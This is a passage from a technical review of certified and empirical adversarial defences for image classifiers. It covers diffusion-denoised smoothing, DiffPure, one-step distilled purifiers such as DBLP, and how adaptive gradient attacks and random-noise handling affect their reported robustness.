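Distillation itself added little accuracy. At a radius of 0.5, the student certified one percentage point more (five images out of 500) than its teacher did in a single run. It saved time, however, by keeping nearly all of the accuracy its teacher reached over several runs. Choosing a better diffusion model and tuning on perceptual distance each added about three points, while tuning on pixel error added nothing.

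The first row is well below the 63.0% that Carlini and colleagues had published for a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and the whole test set, while Li and colleagues used 10,000 copies. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers, and the tuned student's 62.4% is not clearly a record.

A rival method, Diffusion Calibration, tunes the diffusion model with guidance from a particular classifier, an approach closer to the stability loss. With that classifier, it certified 59.2% at a radius of 0.5, against 59.8% for Li and colleagues' tuned student. With a different classifier, it certified 57.2%, against 62.4% for the student. The two methods start from different denoisers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the losses, but it gives no evidence that tuning the denoiser to one classifier is worth the loss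 of generality. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) still uses the idea, training its denoiser on pixel error together with a loss that matches an encoder's features on denoised and clean images.

### Tuning the classifier instead

Li and colleagues also tuned the classifier on denoised images. At a radius of 0.5, this raised certified accuracy from 59.8% to 63.4%, slightly more than tuning the denoiser did. Tuning both raised it to 64.8%.

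Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. If the added noise is $\sigma\varepsilon$ and the diffusion model estimates it as $\sigma\hat{\varepsilon}$, the denoised image is

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma(\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon})$$

The classifier therefore receives the clean image plus any error the denoiser made. Hedayatnia and colleagues apply adversarial training to the noise. For each training image, they draw random noise, shift it one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and train the classifier to label the result correctly. If the denoiser weakened this training attack, as may have happened with ME-Net, the only effect would be lower certified accuracy.

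Their ImageNet results are the highest of the recent figures discussed here:

| Classifier after one-step diffusion | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Tuned on ordinary denoised images | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Tuned on the worst denoising errors | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The certification test covered only 100 images, so the six-point gain at radius 0.5 is six images, and the 74% figure has a standard error of more than four points. The improvement at every radius is encouraging, but its exact size is uncertain.

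*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to pick the noise level $\sigma$ for each image. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, so an attacker cannot change the choice of $\sigma$ within it. On ImageNet, the tuned system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0, beating the previous method of this kind at the first two radii. In the same experiments, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 with no tuning certified more images at those two radii, 64.4% and 52.4%, but none at 2.0.

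### The limits of the guarantee

The certified radius is a Euclidean distance, and it is small. Cohen and colleagues point out that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels to one pixel, or of 8 levels to 1,000 pixels. Attacks under the maximum norm may change every pixel value at once. On a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture, a radius of 0.5 covers all such attacks only up to 0.33/255, less than one brightness level. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 1.75, while the best adversarially trained network keeps about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. These figures are not directly comparable, because the Euclidean ball contains many changes that the maximum norm forbids, and AutoAttack may miss adversarial examples that a proof would have to rule out. Even so, smoothing offers little to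 someone who needs a guarantee at 8/255.

Certification is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for the full set of 50,000 at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card. Diffusion models add to the time. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 images a second, so 100,000 noisy copies of one image take about two minutes, and the whole test set takes two weeks at each noise level. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, although it abstained on 12% of them.

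*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. The method needs fewer samples because it calculates how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. That approximation depends on the network's derivatives, which ordinary smoothing doesn't use, so the results are worth comparing with ordinary sampling when the denoiser has shattered gradients.

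Finally, the guarantee is statistical. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false ones. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, considers this unacceptable for critical uses and argues that reducing the risk takes many more samples. By the formula, however, when all the noisy copies agree, reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. A more practical weakness is that the system votes with a limited number of copies each time it is used, so it may abstain when an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius brings the vote close to a tie.

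## Diffusion purifiers distilled into a single step, 2022 to 2026

The certified defences use a diffusion model to remove noise that the defender added, and their guarantees cover only small perturbations. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) gave the same kind of model the harder task of removing the attacker's perturbation along with the noise. Their method, DiffPure, does not use voting and offers no guarantee. It also runs a large network about 150 times for each ImageNet image, which later researchers reduced to a single run through distillation.

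### DiffPure

DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to the incoming image $x_a$, up to a chosen time $t^*$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\varepsilon$$

Time runs from 0, where there is no noise, to 1, where almost nothing of the image is left, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to nearly 0. A ready-made diffusion model then works backwards from $t^*$ to 0 by following

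$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\;dw$$

Here $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, $dw$ is a small random step, and $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction in which noisy images become more probable. The result goes to an ordinary classifier, and neither network needs new training.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place. Too much destroys the content of the image, and the model may then fill in a different object. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. They also prove that, with high probability, the purified image $\hat{x}$ satisfies

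$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*)$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$. The last two terms limit how far purification can move the image. The first never shrinks, so the bound does not show that purification removes the perturbation. It is smallest at $t^* = 0$, when the defence does nothing.

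Nie and colleagues use $t^* = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and $t^* = 0.15$ for ImageNet at 4/255. The ImageNet setting gives $\alpha \approx 0.79$ with the usual noise schedule. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is about 17 times the 4/255 budget. But an attacker coordinates the changes across pixels. A perturbation that moves all 196,608 values of a 256-by-256 colour image by 4/255 has a Euclidean length of 7.0, about 27 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. The noise therefore hides the perturbation in any one pixel but not across the whole image, so the defence depends heavily on how the reverse process treats the perturbation.

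Purifying one ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds on an older graphics card, compared with 0.06 seconds for the classifier alone. Purification time is proportional to $t^*$.

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the whole purification process, and computing it by ordinary backpropagation takes memory that grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recalculates the intermediate states instead of storing them. Under AutoAttack with gradients averaged over 20 draws of the noise, a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure had 40.93% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.79% on clean images. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute the apparent robustness of such purifiers to flaws in how researchers had computed the gradients.

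### Consistency distillation

The random reverse process has a deterministic counterpart. From any noisy image, a smooth path leads to one clean image, and the diffusion model supplies the direction at each point. Software normally follows this path in many small steps. A consistency model learns to jump straight to the end, so it must give the same clean image from every point on the path:

$$f(z_t, t) = f(z_{t'}, t') \quad \text{for all } t, t'$$

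Training works as follows:

1. Add noise to a training image to get $z_{t'}$, a point at time $t'$.
2. Use the teacher, an ordinary diffusion model, to move along the path to a less noisy point $\hat{z}_t$.
3. Run the student from both points, and adjust it so that its output from the noisier point moves closer to its output from the other.

The loss is the distance between the two outputs:

$$d\big(f_\theta(z_{t'}, t'),\; f_{\theta^-}(\hat{z}_t, t)\big)$$

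where $\theta^-$ is a copy of the student's weights that follows the current ones with a delay.

A student that returned the same grey image for every input would also satisfy the requirement. To rule this out, its designers build the student as a weighted sum:

$$f_\theta(z,t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,z + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,\frac{z - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\hat{\varepsilon}_\theta(z,t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

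Here $\bar{\alpha}_t$ plays the same role as $\alpha(t)$ above, and $\hat{\varepsilon}_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, so the fraction is its estimate of the clean image. As $t$ approaches 0, $c_{\text{skip}}$ becomes 1 and $c_{\text{out}}$ becomes 0, so the student returns its input unchanged. Making the student's outputs agree at neighbouring points then extends the correct output from the clean end of the path to the noisy end.

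### One Step Control Purification

Lei and colleagues call their distilled purifier One Step Control Purification. Its teacher is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator that works on a compressed code, called the latent, instead of pixels. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the image into a latent $z$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns it back into an image. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights.

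Ordinary consistency distillation is poorly suited to purification because the student must return its input when there is almost no noise. If an attack shifts an image's latent from $z$ to $z + \delta$, the student's output for the attacked image approaches $z + \delta$ as the diffusion time $t$ approaches 0. A purifier should return $z from both the clean and the attacked path, but the attacked path ends at $z + \delta$.

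Lei and colleagues therefore treat the perturbation as part of the noise. During training, the student receives

$$z_t^* = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;(\varepsilon + \delta)$$

At $t = 0$ this is the clean latent, so returning the input is now correct. At the noisy end it is $\varepsilon + \delta$, and the student learns to remove both. The perturbation comes from ten steps of PGD on the latent, aimed at a ResNet-50 that classifies the decoded image. Training uses two losses:

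$$\mathcal{L} = d\big(f_\theta(z^*_{t'}, t'),\; f_{\theta^-}(\hat{z}_t, t)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_\theta(z^*_{t'}, t'),\; z\big)$$

The first is the consistency loss with the modified noise. The second compares the output directly with the clean latent, with $\lambda = 0.001$.

This training does not quite match how the purifier works in use. The defender cannot separate $\delta$ from $z$, so the purifier adds noise to the attacked latent as a whole:

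$$z_{adv}(t^*) = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t^*}}\,(z + \delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{t^*}}\;\varepsilon$$

The recommended setting is step 200 of 1,000, where $\bar{\alpha}$ is about 0.75 with Stable Diffusion's usual schedule. At this step, the perturbation has a weight of 0.87 during purification but only 0.50 during training. The training perturbation also targets only the classifier and decoder, not the purifier, so the student is never trained on the perturbations that would damage its output most.

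When the purifier is in use, the student drops the term $c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,z$, which would carry part of the attacked latent straight to the output. It also receives an edge map through an add-on network called ControlNet. The edge map is a line drawing that a fixed edge detector makes from the attacked image. It is meant to keep shapes in place when the noise is strong, but it also gives the attacker a second route into the purifier, since a perturbation can alter the edges.

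The trade-off that Nie and colleagues described reappears in the distilled purifier. The table shows accuracy on 500 ImageNet images, with PGD at a budget of 8/255:

| Step up to which noise is added | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.2% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 81.4% | 56.0% |
| 100 | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| 200 | 79.2% | 66.4% |
| 250 | 76.6% | 68.4% |

Purification time no longer depends on the noise level. Purifying a 512-by-512 image in a single step takes about 0.1 seconds, while Lei and colleagues measured about 27 seconds for DiffPure at that resolution and step 100.

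The modified noise contributed little by itself. Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was already 72.4% with a public consistency model trained in the usual way and no edge map. Training with the modified noise raised it to 72.6%, adding only the edge map raised it to 73.2%, and doing both raised it to 75.0%. On 500 images, these are gains of one, four and 13 images. The 13-image gain may be real, but most of the measured robustness came from a model that had not been trained on adversarial examples.

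### What DBLP changes

*DBLP* keeps the same teacher and general plan but derives a different training input. It starts from the noisy attacked latent and subtracts a share $k_t$ of the perturbation, with $k_t$ running from 0 at the noisiest time $T$ to 1 at the clean end. The derivation chooses $k_t$ so that the formula for each denoising step no longer contains $\delta$, which is unknown when the purifier is in use. The result is the ordinary noisy version of the clean latent, $z_t$, plus a weighted perturbation:

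$$\tilde{z}_t = z_t + w_t\,\delta, \qquad w_t = \frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}} \cdot \frac{\bar{\alpha}_T}{1-\bar{\alpha}_T}$$

The weight on $\delta$ is very small. In Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, where $\bar{\alpha}_T$ is about 0.005, the weight is about 0.001 at step 200 and never exceeds 0.07, so the student trains on almost the same inputs as in ordinary consistency distillation. Yet *DBLP* reports 75.6% accuracy under PGD with this "noise bridge" and 73.5% with ordinary distillation. The bridge is unlikely to have caused the difference unless *DBLP*'s schedule ends much earlier than usual. Chance or the additional loss on the clean latent could also explain it.

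DBLP also replaces the single edge map with a weighted combination of maps from several blurred copies of the image, and sets the detection thresholds automatically. These changes raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.6% and brought the purified images closer to the originals. A "leapfrog" rule for moving along the teacher's path added 0.2 points. At the published settings, this rule is the standard step with the noise term multiplied by 1.6.

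*DBLP* reports 0.2 seconds per image for its own method, 0.8 for One Step Control Purification and 53 for DiffPure. Lei and colleagues had measured 0.1 seconds for One Step Control Purification and 11 for DiffPure. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) timed DiffPure at 4.13 seconds, using 100 steps on a newer graphics card. Distillation clearly makes purification many times faster, but times from different papers cannot show which distilled purifier is faster.

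### Which attacks pass through the purifier

Lei and colleagues define the perturbation in their tests as

$$\delta = \arg\max_\delta \; L\big(C(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $C$ is the classifier. The purifier does not appear in the formula. *DBLP* likewise defines an adversarial example by its effect on the classifier alone, and applies the purifier afterwards. By these definitions, the PGD and AutoAttack results on ImageNet are for oblivious attacks.

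The running times suggest the same conclusion. Lei and colleagues report that an evaluation took 48 hours with GDMP, an earlier diffusion purifier that needs about nine seconds per image. At that speed, purifying 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images once each would take about 50 hours. A 100-step attack through the purifier would run the purifier 100 times for each attacked image.

The accuracy figures are also consistent with oblivious attacks. One Step Control Purification had 74.19% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 74.3% at 8/255, though the second figure comes from a smaller set of images. Doubling the budget should lower accuracy if the attack targets the whole system. PGD, normally the weaker attack, reduced accuracy to 66.4% at 8/255, well below AutoAttack's result at the same noise level. Koo and colleagues' purifier showed the same reversal.

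The table sorts the main ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 by what the attacker's gradient passes through. A dash means the papers introducing the purifiers give no result.

| Attack | Gradient passes through | DiffPure | One Step Control Purification | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, 4/255 | classifier only | – | 73.89% | 75.6% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | classifier only | 67.01% or 73.02% | 74.19% | 74.8% |
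| Diff-PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | classifier, with a stand-in for a purifier | 53.8% | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaging, 4/255 | purifier and classifier | 40.93% | – | – |

The two DiffPure figures for AutoAttack come from Nie and colleagues and Lei and colleagues respectively.

*DBLP* also reports 58.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks bounded by the maximum norm, against 42.20% for DiffPure, but does not say whether the attack took the purifier into account. The result is poor if the attack ignored the purifier, since DiffPure kept 89.58% when Nie and colleagues transferred AutoAttack from the bare classifier. If the attack was computed through the purifier, the result would be the paper's strongest evidence of robustness.

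Both distilled purifiers also did well on face recognition. The attacker tries to make a network identify one person as another, and the defence succeeds if the purified face no longer resembles the target closely enough to be matched. With the ArcFace network, One Step Control Purification succeeded 86.8% of the time and DBLP 82.4%. This is an easier standard than correct classification, because the network does not have to recognise the real person. These attacks also targeted the recognition networks.

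Purifiers without a diffusion model can also pass an oblivious test. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) compare purifiers under attacks they describe as non-adaptive, and find that an autoencoder-based purifier performs well while changing images much less than diffusion-based purifiers do. They show that DiffPure and similar methods alter textures and other details of clean photographs. One Step Control Purification does this too. Its purified images were further from the originals than the adversarial images were, by three standard measures of image quality. The same was true of Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser when measured pixel by pixel.

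### Diff-PGD, a partly adaptive attack

Lei and colleagues present one test as adaptive. It uses Diff-PGD, which Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, designed mainly to make adversarial images look natural. At each step, the attack purifies the current image with a diffusion model $P$ and computes the loss on the purified version:

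$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t}\, L(f(P(x^t)), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This can be very effective. When Xue and colleagues put a ready-made purifier in front of a ResNet-50 and allowed a budget of 16/255, ordinary PGD succeeded 35% of the time and Diff-PGD 88%.

However, Lei and colleagues used version 2 of the attack, the accelerated version released by Xue and colleagues. It replaces the derivative of $P$ with a constant. Since the attack uses only the gradient's sign, this amounts to BPDA with the identity function. This halves the running time and cuts memory use by three quarters, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds the identity a poor approximation for diffusion purifiers, which make substantial changes even to clean images. The results of Nie and colleagues suggest how much the approximation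 can matter. With the same classifier architecture and noise level, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.40% under BPDA with EOT and 70.64% under AutoAttack with gradients from the adjoint method.

Diff-PGD also uses a different purifier from the one Lei and colleagues propose. Xue and colleagues use a public diffusion model that works directly on pixels, and Lei and colleagues do not describe replacing it with their own encoder, student and edge map. The attacker in this test knows that the defender uses some diffusion purifier, but does not attack the one in use.

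Even this limited knowledge helped. At step 250 and a budget of 8/255, One Step Control Purification had 68.4% accuracy under 100 steps of oblivious PGD, but 59.0% under ten steps of Diff-PGD. The results for other classifiers vary widely:

| Classifier | DiffPure | One Step Control Purification | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 49.4% | 56.5% | 59.4% |
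| WideResNet-50-2 | 52.2% | 57.9% | 60.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 42.9% | 49.1% | 52.4% |
| Swin-B | 45.1% | 53.9% | 58.3% |
| ViT-B-16 | 16.6% | 34.1% | 38.2% |

The distilled purifiers lead in every row, but the comparison with DiffPure is uneven. Lei and colleagues ran DiffPure with noise up to step 100 and their own purifier up to step 250. Nie and colleagues had used step 150 for DiffPure on ImageNet, against an attack budget half as large. In the earlier table, going from step 100 to step 250 improved One Step Control Purification by nine points under PGD, more than its 5.2-point lead over DiffPure with a ResNet-50. Equal step numbers would not guarantee a fair test either, because the two models' noise scales differ, so each purifier would need to run at its own best setting.

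*DBLP* repeats the figures for the two older methods and describes the experiment as a test of transfer between classifiers, which is a more accurate label than "adaptive".

### Two scores for DiffPure

Under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255, Lei and colleagues list DiffPure at 73.02%, while *DBLP* lists it at 44.39%. The first figure is for a ResNet-50 and the second for a WideResNet-50-2, but the change of classifier cannot explain the gap. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, the source of the 44.39%, the WideResNet was the more robust of the two:

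| Classifier behind DiffPure | AutoAttack on the classifier alone | AutoAttack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.01% | 40.93% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | not given | 44.39% |

With the ResNet-50, attacking the whole system lowered accuracy by 26 points. The remaining six-point difference between 67.01% and 73.02% probably comes from a better-trained ResNet-50, because clean accuracy with DiffPure also rose in the later tests, from 67.79% to 75.77%.

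The apparent value of distillation depends on which baseline figure is used. One Step Control Purification's 74.19% is 1.17 points above DiffPure's 73.02%, and its lead on clean images is 1.86 points. This is a fair comparison under a weak attack, and it suggests that distillation preserved DiffPure's performance without improving its resistance. *DBLP* instead compares its own 74.8% with a baseline of 44.39%, a lead of 30 points, but its own figure comes from an oblivious attack and the baseline from an adaptive one.

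Both papers also compare their purifiers with adversarially trained networks. The best of these networks has 77.96% accuracy on clean images and 59.64% under AutoAttack, which had full access to the network. An oblivious attack would probably have left its accuracy much closer to the clean figure, as transfer attacks did with Mądry and colleagues' network.

Reported accuracy is still much lower when the attack targets the whole system. Nguyen and colleagues sped up diffusion purification without distillation by using a more efficient diffusion model with 29 steps, and they computed gradients through every step. They report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, which they call a record, and a time of 1.08 seconds per image. That accuracy is 30 points below the published figures for the distilled purifiers and well below the 62.12% of the leading network on RobustBench.

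### Is the distilled purifier deterministic?

Lei and colleagues argue that EOT, which averages gradients over a defence's random choices, is unnecessary because their student is deterministic. The student does always give the same output for the same noisy latent, but the purifier adds fresh Gaussian noise to the latent before the student runs, so the complete defence is random. Their experiments used a fixed random seed of 100, which makes a run repeatable but does not remove the noise from the defence.

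The right attack depends on how the defender deploys the purifier. If the purifier draws new noise for every image, the attacker needs EOT. If it always uses the same noise, a single gradient is exact, so averaging is unnecessary. An attacker who knows the code and the seed can reproduce that noise.

An experiment by Nie and colleagues gives reason to doubt that either version is robust. They replaced DiffPure's random reverse process with the deterministic path, but still added random noise at the start, as One Step Control Purification does. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under adaptive AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They suggest that the deterministic path is more vulnerable because it introduces much less randomness. Consistency distillation trains the student to imitate this path. The student might behave differently, but the result makes it more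 important to test the student against adaptive attacks.

Such a test takes much less computation after distillation. With 20 draws of noise and 150 network runs per draw, one gradient step against DiffPure takes 3,000 forward runs, plus calculating the derivatives, compared with 20 forward runs against a one-step purifier. The encoder, student, decoder and classifier are all differentiable, and the gradient passes through the student only once. The edge detector's thresholds have no useful derivative, but an attacker could replace the detector with a smooth approximation, as in BPDA, or hold the edge map fixed while computing each gradient and recalculate it after every step.

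## Adaptive attacks on diffusion purifiers, 2023 to 2026

The distilled purifiers have mostly been tested against attacks that did not account for the purifier. DiffPure, their slower predecessor, has undergone much harder tests. Nie and colleagues reported about 71% accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Between 2023 and 2026, better attacks on it reduced this to between 42% and 46%.

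### Why long chains are hard to attack

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the whole purification process. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) identifies three obstacles to computing it: the memory backpropagation needs, gradients that can vanish or explode across thousands of network layers, and fresh noise that changes the gradient from run to run.

The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used to save memory, gives exact gradients in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on how precisely the software solves a differential equation. Lee and Kim (2023) show in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the method can make a defence look stronger than it is. They tested SODEF, a defence that also relies on a differential equation, though it is not a diffusion model. Under AutoAttack, the classifier alone had 53.69% accuracy. Adding SODEF appeared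 to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but accuracy fell to 49.28% when it used ordinary backpropagation, so the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

Lee and Kim used the fact that a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. Their attack replaces the purifier's long chain of steps with a shorter one that fits in memory, and backpropagates through that. The resulting gradient is for a slightly different purifier, but it still makes the attack much stronger. With PGD and EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% under adjoint gradients and 46.84% under gradients from the shorter chain. The accuracy of GDMP, which its inventors had tested only with BPDA, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

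Gradient checkpointing avoids the approximation altogether. The attacker runs the purifier once and saves only the image $x_t$ and the random noise at each step. Working backwards from the purified image, the attacker recomputes one step at a time with the same noise, applies the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}$$

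and discards that step's intermediate results before going on to the next. Kang and colleagues introduced this technique to attacks on diffusion purifiers. They combined it with an extra loss that pushes the images in the denoising process away from their counterparts in the noising process.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used checkpointing with 200 steps of plain PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 draws of the noise at each step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used a similar attack with 100 steps. They found that checkpointing doubled the computing time but kept memory use constant. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps of a different kind of purifier, which had 1,500 steps in total.

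The table follows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, always with the same classifier architecture:

| Year | Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AutoAttack | adjoint method | 70.64% |
| 2023 | PGD | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| 2023 | PGD | shorter chain | 46.84% |
| 2026 | PGD | exact, with checkpointing | 43.53% |

Li and colleagues report a parallel series of 71.29% as first published, 51.13% with Lee and Kim's method and 45.83% with exact gradients. The two series probably start at different figures because they use different classifiers. In both, most of the fall comes from switching from adjoint gradients to a shorter chain, and exact gradients lower the figure by another three to five points.

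Li and colleagues also checked whether more computation would strengthen their attack. Accuracy was 45.64% with twice as many draws and 46.16% with twice as many steps, both within the variation between runs. More computation would therefore probably not help, although a different kind of attack might still lower accuracy further.

Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, from the published 40.93% to 22% with a ResNet-50 and from 44.39% to 34% with a WideResNet-50-2. They used only 100 images, so each new figure has a standard error of four to five points, but the drop for the ResNet-50 is much too large to be due to chance.

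Even a standard attack can overstate a purifier's robustness. Using gradients from the shorter chain, Lee and Kim measured 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. They recommend PGD with EOT for these defences and note that AutoAttack may not suit randomised defences. Nguyen and colleagues' 44.23% on ImageNet comes from AutoAttack, so PGD with many EOT draws might give a lower figure.

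### Scoring a defence that makes random choices

An attack's measured success also depends on how many times the tester purifies each finished adversarial example. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on the same 60 images in three separate trials. When they purified each example once, accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. Averaging the classifier's output over 50 purified copies of each example narrowed the range to 55.00% to 58.33%.

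Counting successes carelessly can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Kang and colleagues reported that DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues generated adversarial examples with the same attack, purified them again, and measured 55.49% accuracy with one new purified copy per image and 61.57% with 50. They explain that an attack that stops as soon as one random purification fails may have succeeded only because of an unlucky draw.

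An unlucky draw may be all the attacker needs, however. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, submit every adversarial example ten times and report two scores. One is the average accuracy, and the other counts an image as correct only if the defence gets it right all ten times. If an example fools the purifier on 20% of independent runs, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is

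$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

The stricter score is the relevant one when an attacker can keep uploading the same picture until it gets through, while the average is more relevant when the attacker has only one chance.

Kassis and colleagues, who blamed faulty gradients for much of the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers, evaluated them using a majority vote over several purified copies. In the example above, a vote over 11 copies would be wrong about 1% of the time, but if each copy were wrong 60% of the time, the vote would be wrong about 75% of the time. Averaging had a similar but smaller effect in Du and colleagues' main test, where going from one copy to 50 raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean images from 88.82% to 93.33% but lowered its accuracy under PGD from 43.53% to 41.76%.

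### Robustness that depends on secret noise

Nie and colleagues argued that DiffPure is robust because noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that DiffPure's robustness comes mainly from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. They tested this by giving the attacker the exact random numbers the purifier would use.

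One study compared two ways of denoising. DDPM adds fresh noise at every denoising step, while DDIM follows a deterministic path, so its only randomness is the noise added at the start. When the attacker knew the starting noise, DDIM lost almost all its robustness, but DDPM kept a considerable part. DDPM lost most of its robustness only when the attacker also knew the noise in the denoising steps. This suggests that the starting noise is not enough to remove the perturbation's effect, since knowing its values helped the attacker so much.

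EOT does not give the attacker the same power, because it finds a perturbation that works on average over many draws. A linear example shows the difference. Suppose that the correct class leads by 1.5 and that a perturbation $\delta$ reduces the lead by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3072} (a_i + r_i)\,\delta_i$$

where each $a_i$ is fixed at 0.01 or −0.01, and each $r_i$ is 0.03 or −0.03, chosen at random on every run. An attacker who knows the $r_i$ can match the sign of every $a_i + r_i$, whose average size is 0.03. At a budget of 8/255, this lowers the lead by $0.0314 \times 0.03 \times 3{,}072 \approx 2.89$, which is more than enough. EOT averages the $r_i$ away and finds only the $a_i$. The resulting perturbation lowers the lead by about 0.96, and the image keeps its label.

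In this example, EOT computes the correct average gradient and still fails, so the defence is not masking a gradient that a better estimate would recover. Its robustness is real as long as the noise stays secret. Carlini and colleagues allow defenders to keep fresh random numbers secret, so Liu and colleagues' informed attacker is stronger than those a defence normally has to withstand. Liu and colleagues' result mostly explains where the robustness comes from. The dependence on secret noise becomes a practical weakness if a deployed system uses a fixed or predictable seed, as Lei and colleagues did in their experiments.

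Real purifiers are only partly like the example, since averaging does help against them. Liu and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 with gradients from one draw and from ten:

| Purifier | Clean images | One draw per step | Ten draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26% | 69.04% | 55.96% |
| GDMP | 91.80% | 53.13% | 40.97% |
| DDPM | 85.94% | 60.25% | 47.27% |
| DDIM | 88.38% | 54.59% | 42.19% |

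FlowPure uses a different generative model but has the same weakness. It learns a velocity field that moves images along straight lines from one distribution to another. For a pair of images $x_0$ and $x_1$, its training loss is

$$\big\|v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0)\big\|^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1.$$

In the deterministic variants, $x_0$ is an adversarial example and $x_1$ is the clean image. These variants did best against attackers who knew nothing about the purifier, and they did not reduce accuracy on clean images. But Collaert and colleagues warn that fixed paths can be more vulnerable to adaptive attacks, so they built another variant that starts from Gaussian noise and adds more noise between steps. It was more robust than earlier purifiers under DiffHammer, an attack that searches for random draws on which the purifier is vulnerable, but DiffHammer still sharply reduced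 the accuracy of every purifier they tested, including theirs.

Nguyen and colleagues add extra noise during denoising because they conjecture that it helps to deceive white-box attackers, who have to rely on estimates from the diffusion model.

### Training the denoiser on adversarial examples

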